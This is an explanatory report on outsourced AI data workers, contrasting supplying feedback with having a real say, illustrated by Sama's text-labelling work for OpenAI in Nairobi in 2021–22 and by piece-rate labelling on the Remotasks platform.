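# Outsourced AI data workers: why supplying feedback is not the same as having a say

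## What data workers do, and how feedback differs from having a say

Data workers label, write, rate or check the data that developers use to train and test artificial intelligence (AI) systems. One worker outlines pedestrians in street video for a self-driving car. Another sorts violent text into categories or writes a sample answer to a customer's question. Raters, who matter most here, judge an AI system's output, typically by choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Few data workers are employed by the company whose system they help build. They work through suppliers, often from low-wage countries such as Kenya and the Philippines, and are paid by the hour or by the task.

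Training a chatbot on raters' choices makes it more likely to give the kind of answer they chose. Supplying these choices does not by itself give raters a say in how the chatbot behaves, because a person can supply thousands of judgements without any standing to dispute the question, the rules for answering it, or how the developer uses the answers. How much say a rater has depends on how the developer and its suppliers organise the work, and varies from job to job.

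### How a rater's choice reaches the model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict the next word across a large body of text. Human labelling comes after this stage, according to *Humans in the AI loop*, an explainer from the British campaign group Privacy International. Workers supply labelled examples from which the model learns to tell right responses from wrong ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the model to produce the kinds of output that raters preferred.

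Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks RLHF into four steps: raters compare outputs, the developer combines their answers, the combined answers train a reward model, and the reward model guides the tuning of the language model. Suppose a parent asks how to bring down a child's fever, and the model drafts two answers, one short and confident, the other longer and with advice on when to see a doctor. Two of three raters prefer the longer one. The developer then has to combine the three opinions into one record. Majority rule would record only that the longer answer won, while recording the proportion who preferred it, two thirds, would also show that a rater disagreed.

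The developer uses a large number of such records to train the reward model, a separate model that scores any new answer by how well it fits the raters' choices. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often. Raters take no part in this step. The reward model scores answers that none of them has seen, and a rater has no practical way to tell what a given choice changed. Some newer methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, but the rater's task is the same. Developers can also use another language model to make the comparisons. Coyne cites early studies in which this cheaper substitute did about as well as human raters on benchmarks, or better.

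To label text for a filter, a worker reads a single passage and marks whether it contains, say, a threat or a description of sexual abuse. The developer uses the marks to train a classifier, a program that recognises similar passages, and can then remove such passages from training data or block them in a chatbot's replies. Unlike a rater's comparisons, which affect what the model tends to write, these labels affect what the developer lets through. The labeller also has to read the material that the filter is meant to keep from everyone else. Sama, an outsourcing firm, took on this kind of work for OpenAI in Nairobi in 2021.

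### The chain from developer to worker

*Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, written by Silva for the Dutch research organisation SOMO, traces the suppliers of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia through press reports, union statements and company publications. Together, the five companies used at least 30 suppliers, 20 of them headquartered in the United States. Amazon appeared to use 18. The list is probably incomplete, because it relies on public information, and in 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which labelling services they used for their models.

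These suppliers follow two business models. An outsourcing firm, such as Sama or TELUS Digital, typically employs workers or engages them under contract and sells their labour to developers. A labelling platform, such as Remotasks or Clickworker, is a website that distributes tasks to a large pool of people whom it treats as independent contractors. Platforms usually pay a piece rate, which is a fixed sum per accepted task, however long it took. Silva reports that workers receive this payment only if the client approves the work. If the client dislikes an answer, the worker can therefore be both overruled and unpaid.

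Work comes down the chain with guidelines, the written rules for how to label or rate each item, but workers are often not told what the work is for. Privacy International cites 2023 reporting on Kenyan workers who did not know that Remotasks belonged to the larger data company Scale AI, and some did not know what their labels were for. A worker in that position can hardly take an objection to the client.

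Suppliers have limited room to press such objections. According to Silva, a single technology company sometimes accounts for between 14 and 48 per cent of a supplier's revenue, while the large developers spread their orders over many suppliers. This dependence also leaves workers exposed, as happened at Appen. In 2023 its US-based workers on a Google project, with the support of the Alphabet Workers Union, won a pay rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. The following year Google ended its contract with Appen, which had brought in about 30 per cent of the supplier's revenue. Google cited efficiency, and Silva's account does not prove that the pay rise led to the decision, but the workers' gain depended on a contract that Google could end.

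The companies dispute that they neglect workers. Amazon referred SOMO to standards that require its suppliers to treat workers "with dignity and respect". Appen pointed to new rates that give all contributors at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage. Scale AI answered that its contractors choose when and how much to work, and that it has safeguards to keep earnings at or above local minimum wages. These replies concern pay and treatment, which matter a good deal, but better pay may not give raters any more influence over the guidelines.

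### Feedback and voice

Feedback here means an answer to someone else's question, which the buyer of the answer may use or discard. Voice means the standing to object to the question, the rules or the result, and to have the objection answered or acted on.

Suppose a rater thinks both answers to the fever question would put the child at risk. The form has no option for this, so the rater picks the less dangerous answer. That choice is feedback, and so is a note in a comment box that nobody has to read. The rater would have a say if the people who wrote the form had to either add a "both unsafe" option or explain why they won't.

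The term "voice" comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, whose 1970 book described two ways people can respond when a firm or organisation disappoints them. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. The contrast between voice and feedback is not his. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, an essay looking back on the book, Hirschman (1980) used "feedback" for what managers learn from both exit and voice, and held that an organisation that receives too little of it will deteriorate.

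Hirschman thought managers usually learned more from voice than from exit, because the information is "rich and detailed as compared to the bareness and blankness of silent exit". They may learn nothing from exit if unhappy customers circulate among equally poor suppliers, so that each supplier gains as many as it loses. Hirschman was writing about customers and members, and data workers sell their labour, but a platform that can replace every worker who leaves would seem to learn as little from the departures.

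He also argued that voice is especially valuable where neither side yet knows what makes a good service, as with day care for small children. Its purpose there is to educate the producer rather than to protect the customer. This argument fits rating work rather closely. Developers turn to RLHF because people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write down what makes it good. If the guidelines are a first attempt at a standard that nobody has fully worked out, even a developer with no interest in workers' rights would benefit from hearing the objections of the people who apply them all day.

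Outsourcing makes such objections harder to deliver. Hirschman described merging a firm with its supplier as a way to make voice routine, since the merged organisation has an established way to settle disputes between its parts. A developer that outsources its data work does the opposite, which puts at least one commercial contract between the rater and whoever wrote the guidelines.

### Participation without power

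Being asked for an opinion is weaker than voice in this sense. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, graded participation by how much power people have over the outcome. She drew most of her examples from federal programmes for poor urban neighbourhoods, such as Model Cities, on which she had advised the US housing department. The bottom two of her ladder's eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, are substitutes for participation. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are tokenism, because people may hear, speak and advise but officials keep the right to decide. People gain some power to decide only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

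Arnstein wrote that people on the rungs of informing and consultation "have a voice", using the word more loosely than the definition above. She complained that nothing obliged anyone to heed them, and that consultation alone "offers no assurance that citizen concerns and ideas will be taken into account". She also showed how survey answers can depend on which options people know about. Survey after survey found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of the women had answered without knowing what else was on offer. Arnstein suspected that playgrounds would have ranked lower if the mothers had known that free prepaid health insurance was possible.

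Pay does not move anyone up the ladder, since Arnstein noted that a programme could employ poor residents at any of the eight rungs, whether to use their skills, to placate them or to co-opt them. Partnership required more than jobs. In Philadelphia, residents' leaders refused to endorse a finished application of more than 400 pages and threatened to protest unless the city gave them time to revise it. They won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for their own organisation and staff, and the power to hold plans back from the city council until the two sides had negotiated their differences. The council kept a final veto under federal law. But Arnstein wrote that once partners have agreed the ground rules, neither side can change them alone, and few data workers have that protection against changes to their guidelines.

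Arnstein acknowledged some of the ladder's limits. Neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc, and real programmes might need 150 rungs with less sharp distinctions between them. Applying the ladder to AI raises a further problem, because Arnstein began from the claim of the governed to take part in their own government, and the residents she wrote about lived in the neighbourhoods that officials were planning. It would take a separate argument to show that rating a chatbot's answers in Nairobi gives someone a comparable claim over the chatbot.

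Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warned against "participation-washing", the use of participatory language to disguise involvement that may be extractive. They count data workers as participants already. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk labelled the millions of pictures in ImageNet, a dataset developers used to build many image-recognition tools, and so contributed to all of those tools. They call this participation as work. They distinguish it from participation as consultation, in which designers seek people's views for a short project and may ignore those views, and from participation as justice, which requires long partnerships with shared benefits.

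For participation as work, they call for consent, a way to opt out, and fair pay. A developer could provide all of these without changing the question it asks raters. Their idea of long-term partnership would give participants influence over the design itself, but they doubt that it fits companies whose profits depend on spreading one product across many settings at little extra cost.

*Power to the People?* (2022), a paper on participatory AI, describes a precedent for involvement that mainly serves the product. In the 1970s and 1980s, large US corporations brought office workers into the design of office technology to raise quality and save time and money. According to the paper, this arrangement did not need to benefit the workers and was very unlikely to empower them. The paper also states that "To participate, requires knowing that one is participating." By that test, the Kenyan workers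 who did not know what their labels were for were supplying data, not participating.

### Extension, evidence and authority

How much an AI system's designers should defer to a rater depends on the rater's role. Coyne distinguishes three roles: extension, evidence and authority. In extension, raters apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide, so the designers have no reason to keep an answer they disagree with. Raters who supply evidence tell the designers about facts or a community's views, which don't depend on what the designers want, so ignoring these raters would be irrational. Raters with authority decide in the designers' place, and their answer counts because of whom they represent, even if the designers think it is mistaken.

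Each role calls for different wording, people and checks. One common check scores workers' accuracy against reference answers that the client or a senior reviewer sets in advance. Another, inter-rater agreement, measures how often raters give the same answer to the same item.

| Role | Example of a prompt | Whom to choose | Suitable checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | "Which best fits company policy?" | People likely to judge as the designers would | Reference answers and inter-rater agreement |
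| Evidence about a fact | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | People with knowledge of the subject | Inter-rater agreement |
| Evidence about a community's views | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Neither, since people's views really do differ |
| Authority | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | A random, representative sample of the public | Neither, for the same reason |

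Coyne finds it implausible that a lone rater has authority merely by being a rater. Raters would have authority only if they formed a group that represents the public, a kind of "mini-legislature", and the developer consented to follow its decisions. A workforce that a supplier has recruited for speed and low cost does not represent the public, whatever the developer intends.

A developer also cannot combine extension with authority in one judgement, a mixture Coyne calls "flatly inconsistent". A panel has authority because it represents the public independently of what the designers want. Extension requires designers to select raters who agree with them, train raters on worked examples and overrule those who stray, and each of these practices reduces that independence. Wanting whatever the panel wants does not seem to resolve the conflict, because designers must still either keep the right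 to overrule the panel, and with it the decision, or give both up. Coyne does accept a nested arrangement of this kind between extension and evidence, where the designers' own wish is that raters track some outside standard.

Evidence and authority are easier to combine, as in a jury, whose verdict people accept both because it tends to be right and because of how the court chose the jurors. Coyne also recommends dividing the work by subject. A company might set the chatbot's tone itself, ask knowledgeable raters about drug doses, and let a representative panel decide whether the chatbot should take a position on who won the 2020 US election.

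There is a reasonable case for extension, and so for giving raters no power over some outputs. The developer owns the system, its reputation is affected by how the system addresses people, and nobody is wronged when a company chooses a formal tone over an excited one. Extension also leaves the developer clearly responsible for harm. Coyne objects instead to a company advertising its raters' independent judgement while keeping control, because blame for a bad output may then appear to shift towards people who could not have prevented it.

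Coyne's roles specify whose judgement determines an output, but not whether a rater has voice. A rater who applies company policy without any authority over it may still be entitled to report that two rules contradict each other and to receive an answer. Members of a public panel may cast binding votes on a question they had no chance to change.

### Five questions for comparing the cases

None of these writers offers a test for paid data work, so the questions below are original to this report. They are separate because a job can do well on one and badly on another.

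1. Who sets the question and the rules? Arnstein's playground surveys show how much the choice of options can decide before anyone answers. A rater who helps to draft the guidelines has more influence than one who receives them finished.

2. Can a worker answer against the rules without penalty? The penalty may be a rejected task and a lost fee, a lower accuracy score, or removal from the project. Where workers expect any of these, an answer that follows the guidelines may not reveal what the worker thinks.

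3. Is an objection owed a reply? A chat channel or a comment box lets workers raise a problem. It gives them voice only if someone with control over the rules has to respond, and a supplier's team leader may not have that control.

4. Does the answer bind the developer? In most rating work it does not, and for matters such as tone there may be no reason why it should. The question has most force where a developer claims that its raters represent the public.

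5. Can the worker object or leave without losing needed income? Hirschman conceded in his later essay that he had taken the cheapness of exit too much for granted. He also observed that party members with nowhere else to go often use voice with special energy, but a party cannot usually drop such members by sending them no more tasks. For a worker who depends on the next task, complaint and departure may carry the same price. Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a teaching summary of Hirschman's book, treats the closing of both routes as a sign of oppression.

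## Sama's labelling work for OpenAI in Nairobi, 2021–22

From November 2021 to March 2022, workers at Sama's office in Nairobi read and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Perrigo (2023) gave the fullest account of the job in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, an investigation for TIME. He read hundreds of pages of internal documents from both companies, including payslips, and interviewed four Sama employees who had worked on the project. All four spoke anonymously because they feared for their livelihoods.

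The documents are good evidence for the contracts, the billing and the date of the cancellation. The daily workload is less certain, because three of the employees told Perrigo about it and Sama disputes their account. Accounts from four people can establish what happened to them, but not how common it was among their colleagues.

Other workers later spoke under their own names. In *It's destroyed me completely*, published in the Guardian, Rowe (2023) interviewed Mophat Okinyi, one of four former workers who had asked the Kenyan government to investigate their conditions. Rowe reports that the petitioners counted 51 people on the OpenAI account, while Perrigo put the workforce at around three dozen. The petitioners also said nobody had adequately warned them how brutal the texts would be.

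### Labelling text for a filter

OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-3, was trained on a vast amount of internet text and was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. Cleaning that text by hand would have taken hundreds of people decades, so OpenAI set out to train a detector on labelled examples, as social media companies had already done for hate speech. OpenAI confirmed to Perrigo that Sama's workers contributed to such a detector, that it later built the detector into ChatGPT, and that the work also helped remove toxic text from training data.

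The workers were therefore labelling text for a filter, not rating chatbot answers. Press coverage has sometimes been unclear about this. For instance, Business Today's *Kenyan OpenAI Workers Fight for Safer Workplaces, Higher Pay* presents former Sama workers' accounts of watching people being killed as part of the OpenAI job. These accounts don't fit a text-labelling project and may describe other work, since Sama also moderated images and videos for Facebook.

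Richard Mathenge, who led one of the OpenAI teams, told TheWrap that his team worked nine hours a day, five days a week. They read explicit passages and sorted them into categories, including child sexual abuse material. This was extension in Coyne's terms, and OpenAI had a fair claim to draw the distinctions itself, since it would have to answer for what its filter blocked or let through. But labellers who apply a company's judgement need to know what it is and have enough time to apply it.

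### Contracts and pay

OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total. Sama divided the workers into three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, and Perrigo calculated that the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 of that, depending on seniority and performance. The companies disputed or gave a different account of several of his findings.

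| Point | Perrigo's finding | Sama's reply | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250, according to three employees | 70 | OpenAI set no productivity targets |
| Take-home pay per hour | About $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 | Sama was responsible for pay |
| Hourly rate of $12.50 | Six to nine times what workers took home | The rate also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders | None reported |
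| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful, according to all four employees; two had only the option of group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time | OpenAI had understood that workers could have one-to-one counselling and refuse any work without penalty |
| Value of the contracts | About $200,000 agreed | OpenAI did not pay the full sum, because the work ended early | About $150,000 over the whole partnership |

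Most of the workers were agents, the most junior labellers. Three employees said that an agent's basic salary was 21,000 Kenyan shillings a month, then about $170. Sama added a monthly bonus of around $70 because the material was explicit, and paid commission to workers who met targets for accuracy and speed. An agent who exceeded every target took home $1.44 an hour instead of $1.32. Quality analysts, who checked the agents' labels, could earn up to $2 an hour. Sama declined to say which jobs paid close to $3.74, the top of its own range.

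Some former workers have given lower figures. One man who had worked for an OpenAI subcontractor in Nairobi told the Spanish broadcaster laSexta, in *Trabajando sin descanso a 0,85 céntimos la hora*, that he earned $0.85 an hour. This may be the same wage without the bonus, because $170 over 22 nine-hour shifts is $0.86 an hour. With the bonus, the hourly wage is $1.21 over 22 shifts or $1.33 over 20.

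The gap between $12.50 and $1.32 shows how little of OpenAI's spending reached the people who did the reading. It does not show how much profit Sama made, since the company had to pay for supervision, offices and benefits out of the difference. The bonus made up nearly 30 per cent of an agent's fixed pay, and a worker received it only while reading the explicit material. OpenAI believed that workers could refuse such material without penalty, but if refusing meant moving to other work and losing the bonus, workers who refused took a pay cut.

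The commission for accuracy raises a similar problem. Quality analysts checked the agents' labels, so an agent with an unusual but defensible reading of a passage may have had to choose between that reading and the one an analyst was likely to accept. Perrigo does not say how Sama scored such cases. Meeting all the targets added 12 cents an hour, which was modest but not trivial for someone earning $1.32.

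### Time per passage

Perrigo reported that the passages ran from around 100 words to well over 1,000. The table below divides a nine-hour shift by each reported workload, including the 700 passages that Okinyi told Rowe he sometimes read in a day. It assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute, with no time for breaks or for choosing a label.

| Passages per shift | Who gave the figure | Minutes per passage | Words a person could read in that time |
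|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | Okinyi, as his maximum | 0.8 | 190 |
| 250 | Three employees, upper figure | 2.2 | 540 |
| 150 | Three employees, lower figure | 3.6 | 900 |
| 70 | Sama | 7.7 | 1,930 |

At this speed, a 1,000-word passage takes four minutes to read. A labeller with 250 passages to finish would have about half that time for each. With 150, the labeller would run out of time just before the end of each passage. With 70, the labeller would have more than three and a half minutes left after reading each one to reread it or write a question to a supervisor.

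These are averages, however, and a labeller could save time on short passages and spend it on long ones. Suppose every passage had either 100 or 1,000 words, each label took half a minute to choose, and the labeller took an hour's break. The labeller could then read every passage in a workload of 250 if no more than about a quarter were long, or in a workload of 150 if no more than nearly two thirds were. So even the employees' higher figure does not prove that anyone labelled text without reading it. But it would have left little extra time for difficult passages, and long passages are more likely to be difficult because a story can change direction several times in 1,000 words.

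The contract figures allow a rough check of the competing workload claims. At $12.50 an hour, $150,000 pays for 12,000 hours, or about 1,300 nine-hour shifts. At Sama's figure of 70 passages a shift, the workers would have labelled roughly 93,000 passages, which fits Perrigo's statement that OpenAI sent "tens of thousands" of snippets. At 150, they would have labelled about 200,000. This favours Sama's figure only weakly, because the employees' figures would fit just as well if two or three people labelled each passage. The number of hours is also puzzling, since three dozen people working full time would have used them up in less than two months. Either some of them spent only part of their time on the project, or Sama billed for fewer hours than they worked.

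OpenAI may well be right that it set no targets, but that doesn't settle who was responsible for the pace. A client that pays by the hour for a fixed sum has an interest in how much work it gets, and the supplier has to turn that interest into a daily target. The pace affected the employees as well as the labels. They told Perrigo that they rarely saw a counsellor because of the pressure to get through more work. All four said the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a description of a sexual act in front of a child, and said that by Friday he was disturbed from thinking about what he had read all week.

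### A question with no recorded answer

In early March 2022, a Sama labeller was reading a sexually explicit story whose opening made clear that one character had not consented. Later that character began to respond, and the labeller could no longer tell whether the passage counted as sexual violence. She asked OpenAI's researchers how to label it. Perrigo found her question in a document that contains no reply. OpenAI declined to comment on the episode, and the labeller did not respond to his interview request.

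A researcher may have answered her in a call or in another document, so we can't conclude that OpenAI ignored her. People on both sides may also have been losing interest in unresolved questions by that date, because Sama had told the workers in late February that the OpenAI work was ending, and it delivered the last batch of labels in March. But the filter would keep using the labels after the contract ended, and a wrong label in the last batch would do as much damage as one in the first.

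Her question was about the rule as much as the story. The answer is yes if a passage counts as sexual violence whenever any part of it describes rape, but less clear if the label depends on how the passage reads as a whole. A filter trained on the second rule might let through stories that present rape as something the victim comes to enjoy. OpenAI could reasonably have chosen a strict rule for a chatbot used by the general public, or a narrower one that would not block serious fiction about abuse. The choice belonged to OpenAI, and the labeller had noticed that someone needed to make it. Hirschman valued voice because it can teach producers this kind of thing.

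Without an answer, the labeller would have had to guess. Her guess would have looked the same in the training data as a label she was sure of. Another labeller could have guessed the opposite about a similar story, and the classifier would have learned from both. A box marked "unclear" would at least have recorded the doubt, though OpenAI would still have had the job of resolving it.

This labeller was better placed than many data workers because she knew who the client was and could ask its researchers a question. But as far as the document shows, she had no assurance of a reply. At 150 passages a shift, anyone who spent four minutes writing a question also fell a passage behind, and Sama paid commission for speed.

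### The image request and the cancellation

In February 2022, Sama began a separate pilot for OpenAI to collect sexual and violent images. It delivered 1,400 images for $787.50, about 56 cents each. According to a billing document that Perrigo reviewed, some were in OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. Such images are illegal in the United States, where both companies have their headquarters.

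Sama and OpenAI disagree about how this happened. Sama said the agreement did not mention illegal content, and that OpenAI sent "additional instructions" covering some illegal categories after work had begun. OpenAI called it a miscommunication, saying it had never wanted such material and had told Sama so as soon as it learned of the attempt to collect it. OpenAI also said it had not opened the files and so could not confirm what they contained.

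Sama said that its East Africa team raised concerns with executives "right away", and that the company then stopped the pilot, gave notice that it would cancel all its other OpenAI projects, and dismissed the people who had accepted the request without proper vetting. By this account, Sama acted on its staff's objection to a client's request, which is the closest the case comes to staff having a say. However, Sama did not specify whether the people who objected were labellers or managers. The objection also concerned material that was probably illegal, so the company could hardly have overruled it. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how Sama would have handled a complaint about the workload.

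All four employees whom Perrigo interviewed said their managers had given a different reason for the cancellation. They had blamed a TIME investigation, published on 14 February, of Sama's work for Facebook, in which moderators watched videos of executions and child abuse for as little as $1.50 an hour. Three days after it appeared, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, told senior colleagues that the company would be "winding down the OpenAI work". Both explanations could be true, since the pilot and the article both date from February, and a company worried about bad publicity would have had good reason to drop a client whose request involved illegal images.

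In late February Sama's human resources staff called the workers to a meeting to announce the decision. One worker recalled being told that Sama did not want to expose its employees to such content again. "We replied that for us, it was a way to provide for our families," the worker said. The contracts had eight months left. Sama moved most of the workers to lower-paying jobs without the explicit-content bonus, and others lost their jobs. Losing the bonus alone reduced an agent's monthly pay from about $240 to $170.

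The workers' reply does not mean they thought the job was harmless. Okinyi told Rowe that it had damaged his mental health. In July 2023 he said on The Journal, a Wall Street Journal podcast, that he was "very proud" to have helped make ChatGPT safe. He added that he kept asking himself, "Was my input worth what I received in return?"

There is a good argument for Sama's decision to stop the work. People who badly need money may accept work that injures them, so safety rules often forbid dangerous work even to people who would volunteer for it. An employer that learns a job is traumatising its staff should not need their permission to stop it. But stopping the work did not require the workers to bear so much of the cost. Sama might have kept paying the bonus for the eight months left on the contracts, made sure that nobody lost a job, or asked the teams whether a lower workload and better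 counselling would make the text work tolerable. It may not have been able to afford this, because OpenAI's payments would have stopped. By the workers' account, they learned of the decision only after Sama had made it, and their objection did not change it.

In Hirschman's terms, Sama chose exit when it left a client whose demands it found unacceptable. Its workers had to leave the project too, whether or not they wanted to. In January 2023 the company announced that it would end all its remaining work with sensitive content, including a $3.9 million moderation contract with Facebook, cutting about 200 jobs in Nairobi. Mathenge and other former moderators turned to bodies outside the company, and within months they had voted to form a union and petitioned parliament, as Perrigo reported in a later profile.

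### Whether the jobs left people better off

Sama has long presented its jobs as a route out of poverty, and there is serious evidence for the claim from before the OpenAI contracts. In *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021) report a randomised trial they ran with the company. It covered 1,115 applicants to Sama's free ten-day course in digital work, most of them young people from low-income districts with little experience of formal employment. Of these, 281 received nothing, 286 could take the course, and 548 could take the course and also received a referral for a job at Sama. About half of those referred went on to work there.

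About two and a half years later, the people with a referral earned 37 per cent more on average than those who had received nothing, and their unemployment rate was 10 percentage points lower. Women's earnings were 60 per cent higher and men's 26 per cent higher. The referral group also rated their life satisfaction half a point higher on a ten-point scale. People who had only taken the course showed no statistically significant improvement, so the benefit came from the job. The referral group's averages include everyone Sama did not hire, so the gain for those it did hire must have been larger.

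Much of the gain came from working more hours. The referral group worked 22 per cent more hours a week than the group that received nothing, and earned only about 12 per cent more per hour on average. This was still a real improvement for people who had been short of work, and those who had left Sama by the final survey continued to earn more than people without a referral.

The trial cannot show that the OpenAI job left people better off, because its last interviews took place in the spring of 2020, more than a year before that job began. Workers then were doing tasks such as image tagging for clients like Google and Walmart, so the researchers had no reason to measure the effects of reading about child abuse for nine hours a day. A higher income could outweigh those effects for some people but not others.

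The sources also appear to conflict on pay. Atkin and colleagues put the average Sama package, including benefits, at $301 a month, and both they and J-PAL's summary of the trial, *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*, describe it as two and a half times the formal minimum wage. But Perrigo found that agents on the OpenAI project took home less than $1.52 an hour, the legal minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi. The accounts probably differ because Kenya has no single minimum wage. The trial's comparison implies a minimum of about $120 a month, while the receptionist's minimum comes to about $300 for 22 nine-hour shifts, so a Sama salary that was generous by the trial's standard could still be ordinary for a receptionist.

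The trial also helps to explain why the workers objected to losing work that was harming them. In the group that received nothing, 30 per cent were unemployed at the final survey. A Sama job was better than what most applicants could expect to find elsewhere, so workers had reason to want to keep it and to avoid risking it by complaining.

Cant, Ustek Spilda and colleagues (2023), in *Fairwork AI Ratings 2023*, found this fear throughout Sama's East African offices. They work for Fairwork, a research project based at the University of Oxford that scores companies out of ten on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Sama invited them in, and they conducted 46 interviews, some with workers they had found without the company's knowledge. They visited in April and May 2023, after Sama had stopped handling sensitive content, so their findings concern the employer rather than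 the OpenAI project.

At first Sama appeared to meet none of the five standards. Many workers were on contracts of one or three months, and some had been renewing them for years. Managers could drop a worker by letting the contract lapse, and workers who had fallen behind on their targets knew they had to catch up before the renewal date. One woman in Uganda had a target of 500 tasks a day when she started on an annotation project in 2019, and it had since risen to 800. Workers described a "culture of fear" in which they avoided raising problems with managers. Senior management said it had not known how widespread the one-month contracts were.

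Sama responded with 24 changes, including a commitment to longer contracts and pay rises of up to 15 per cent, and Cant and colleagues raised its score to five. They gave it no points for management or representation. Sama held forums and meetings at which workers could comment, but it did not have to act on their comments. An earlier reform, the "ethics guild" that Sama set up in 2022 after criticism of its working conditions, had more force. The guild reviews new projects before Sama accepts them and can attach conditions, and its reviews have led Sama to turn some work away. Such a body might have stopped the image pilot before it began. Whether it would have given the labellers a say depends on how many of them sit on it, and Cant and colleagues describe its membership only as "multistakeholder".

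By the end of 2025 the score had fallen to three. Fairwork (2025) could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of the 24 changes, and the company had not made one-year contracts the default as promised. The lower score does not prove that conditions had worsened, and Fairwork found that some had improved. In 2023 the researchers gave credit for several promises, but in 2025 they counted only promises that had led to concrete improvements. They also had less access in 2025, because Sama took part but did not let them visit its offices or survey its whole workforce. They instead recruited 32 workers through unions, other contacts and social media, which may have attracted people with grievances.

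From August 2025, Sama's lowest monthly salary in Kenya was 30,805 shillings, nearly 50% more than an agent's basic salary on the OpenAI project, before adjusting for inflation. Fairwork still judged this to be below a living wage, because Sama's calculation left out the cost of feeding a worker's dependants. Sama also had a new policy that recognised the right to join a union, and channels for grievances and whistleblowing.

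The workers' accounts of speaking up had changed less. Sama still offered no permanent contracts, and when one contract ended a worker might wait without pay for the next, which staff called being "benched". Several said fear of this kept them quiet. One told Fairwork that when staff asked for higher salaries or shorter hours, management replied, "You have a choice; you can quit." Sama has since promised not to consider workers' past grievances when deciding whether to renew their contracts, and to give staff yearly figures on how it handles complaints. When Fairwork finalised Sama's score in October 2025, the company was still putting these measures in place.

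## Remotasks: piece-rate pay, long rulebooks and sudden closure

Most people who worked through Remotasks had much less support than Sama's labellers, who had an office, a supervisor and a monthly salary. At least one Sama labeller could also ask OpenAI's researchers a question. Remotasks belongs to Scale AI, a San Francisco company that sells training data to AI developers and the US military. Its workers were mostly in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and numbered more than 240,000, according to the Remotasks website in 2023.

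Two investigations from that year describe the work in detail. For *AI Is a Lot of Work*, a joint article for The Verge and New York Magazine, Dzieza (2023) interviewed more than two dozen data workers around the world and signed up for Remotasks himself. The Washington Post's *Behind the AI boom, an army of overseas workers in ‘digital sweatshops’* (2023) draws on interviews with 36 current and former freelancers, internal company messages and payment records from the Philippines. Many workers in both articles withheld their full names for fear of losing their accounts.

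### From sign-up to the first paid task

To sign up, Dzieza entered little more than his contact details, internet speed and type of computer. He then chose from courses with names such as Glue Swimsuit and Poster Macadamia. He had to complete the course without pay and pass a test before he could earn anything. Remotasks kept monitoring workers' performance after the test, and a worker who guessed wrong could be removed from a project. Surge AI, a competitor, paid people for its training courses, according to the workers Dzieza interviewed.

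In Nairobi, Remotasks also trained recruits in person. A graduate whom Dzieza calls Joe had been labelling street footage for CloudFactory, an outsourcing firm. A clip of a few seconds took him eight hours and earned him about $10. In 2019 he took a job running a boot camp for Remotasks at four times the pay. Fifty recruits arrived every two weeks, and more than half usually dropped out. The rest went home to work alone on projects with names like Crab Generation and Pillbox Bratwurst, usually without knowing who had ordered the work or why.

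Scale AI said in *Scale and Remotasks* (2023), its response to such reporting, that it set up Remotasks as a separate platform to protect its customers' confidentiality. The labels a developer orders reveal a lot about what it is building. In an interview on Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2023), Dzieza said that companies also told workers not to discuss their jobs, even with colleagues.

The secrecy made it harder for workers to judge their own labels. Victor, who started on Remotasks as a student in Nairobi, once spent 36 hours without sleep labelling elbows, knees and heads in photographs of crowds, with no idea what the labels were for. A half-hidden elbow might matter a great deal for a system that recognises people's posture and hardly at all for one that counts people, so someone in his position can't tell whether it matters. A few workers got the information from the product itself. Anna,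 who rated a chatbot for Remotasks from Texas, asked it what its purpose was, and it gave her a link to the website of Google DeepMind, which had built it.

### The 43-page clothing guide

The course Dzieza picked taught people to label clothing in social media photos. The basic rule was to label anything a real person could wear. In the test he saw a picture of a magazine with photographs of women in dresses, reasoned that nobody can wear a photograph, and got the answer wrong. A blouse reflected in a mirror also counted as real clothing. By the time he reached the paid work, the guidelines had grown to 43 printed pages. Workers had to label shoes but not flippers, leggings but not tights, and costumes but not armour. They had to ignore towels, even when someone was wearing one.

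Rules like these keep the training examples consistent. An image model can't tell a shirt from its reflection in a mirror, so if workers label only the shirt, the model learns from contradictory examples and the client's engineers have to ask for a new rule. A former Scale employee told Dzieza that the rules start out fairly simple, but after the engineers see the first thousand images, they notice cases they hadn't thought of and begin to argue with each other.

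As at Sama, this was extension, and the client had good reason to want everyone to label reflections the same way. But no guide could cover everything. Workers on another project had to label people directing traffic, and it wasn't clear whether to include traffic directors who were eating lunch on the pavement. The answer could matter if the labels were for a self-driving car, which must obey a director on duty but only has to avoid hitting one at lunch. The rules didn't cover this case, so each worker had to guess.

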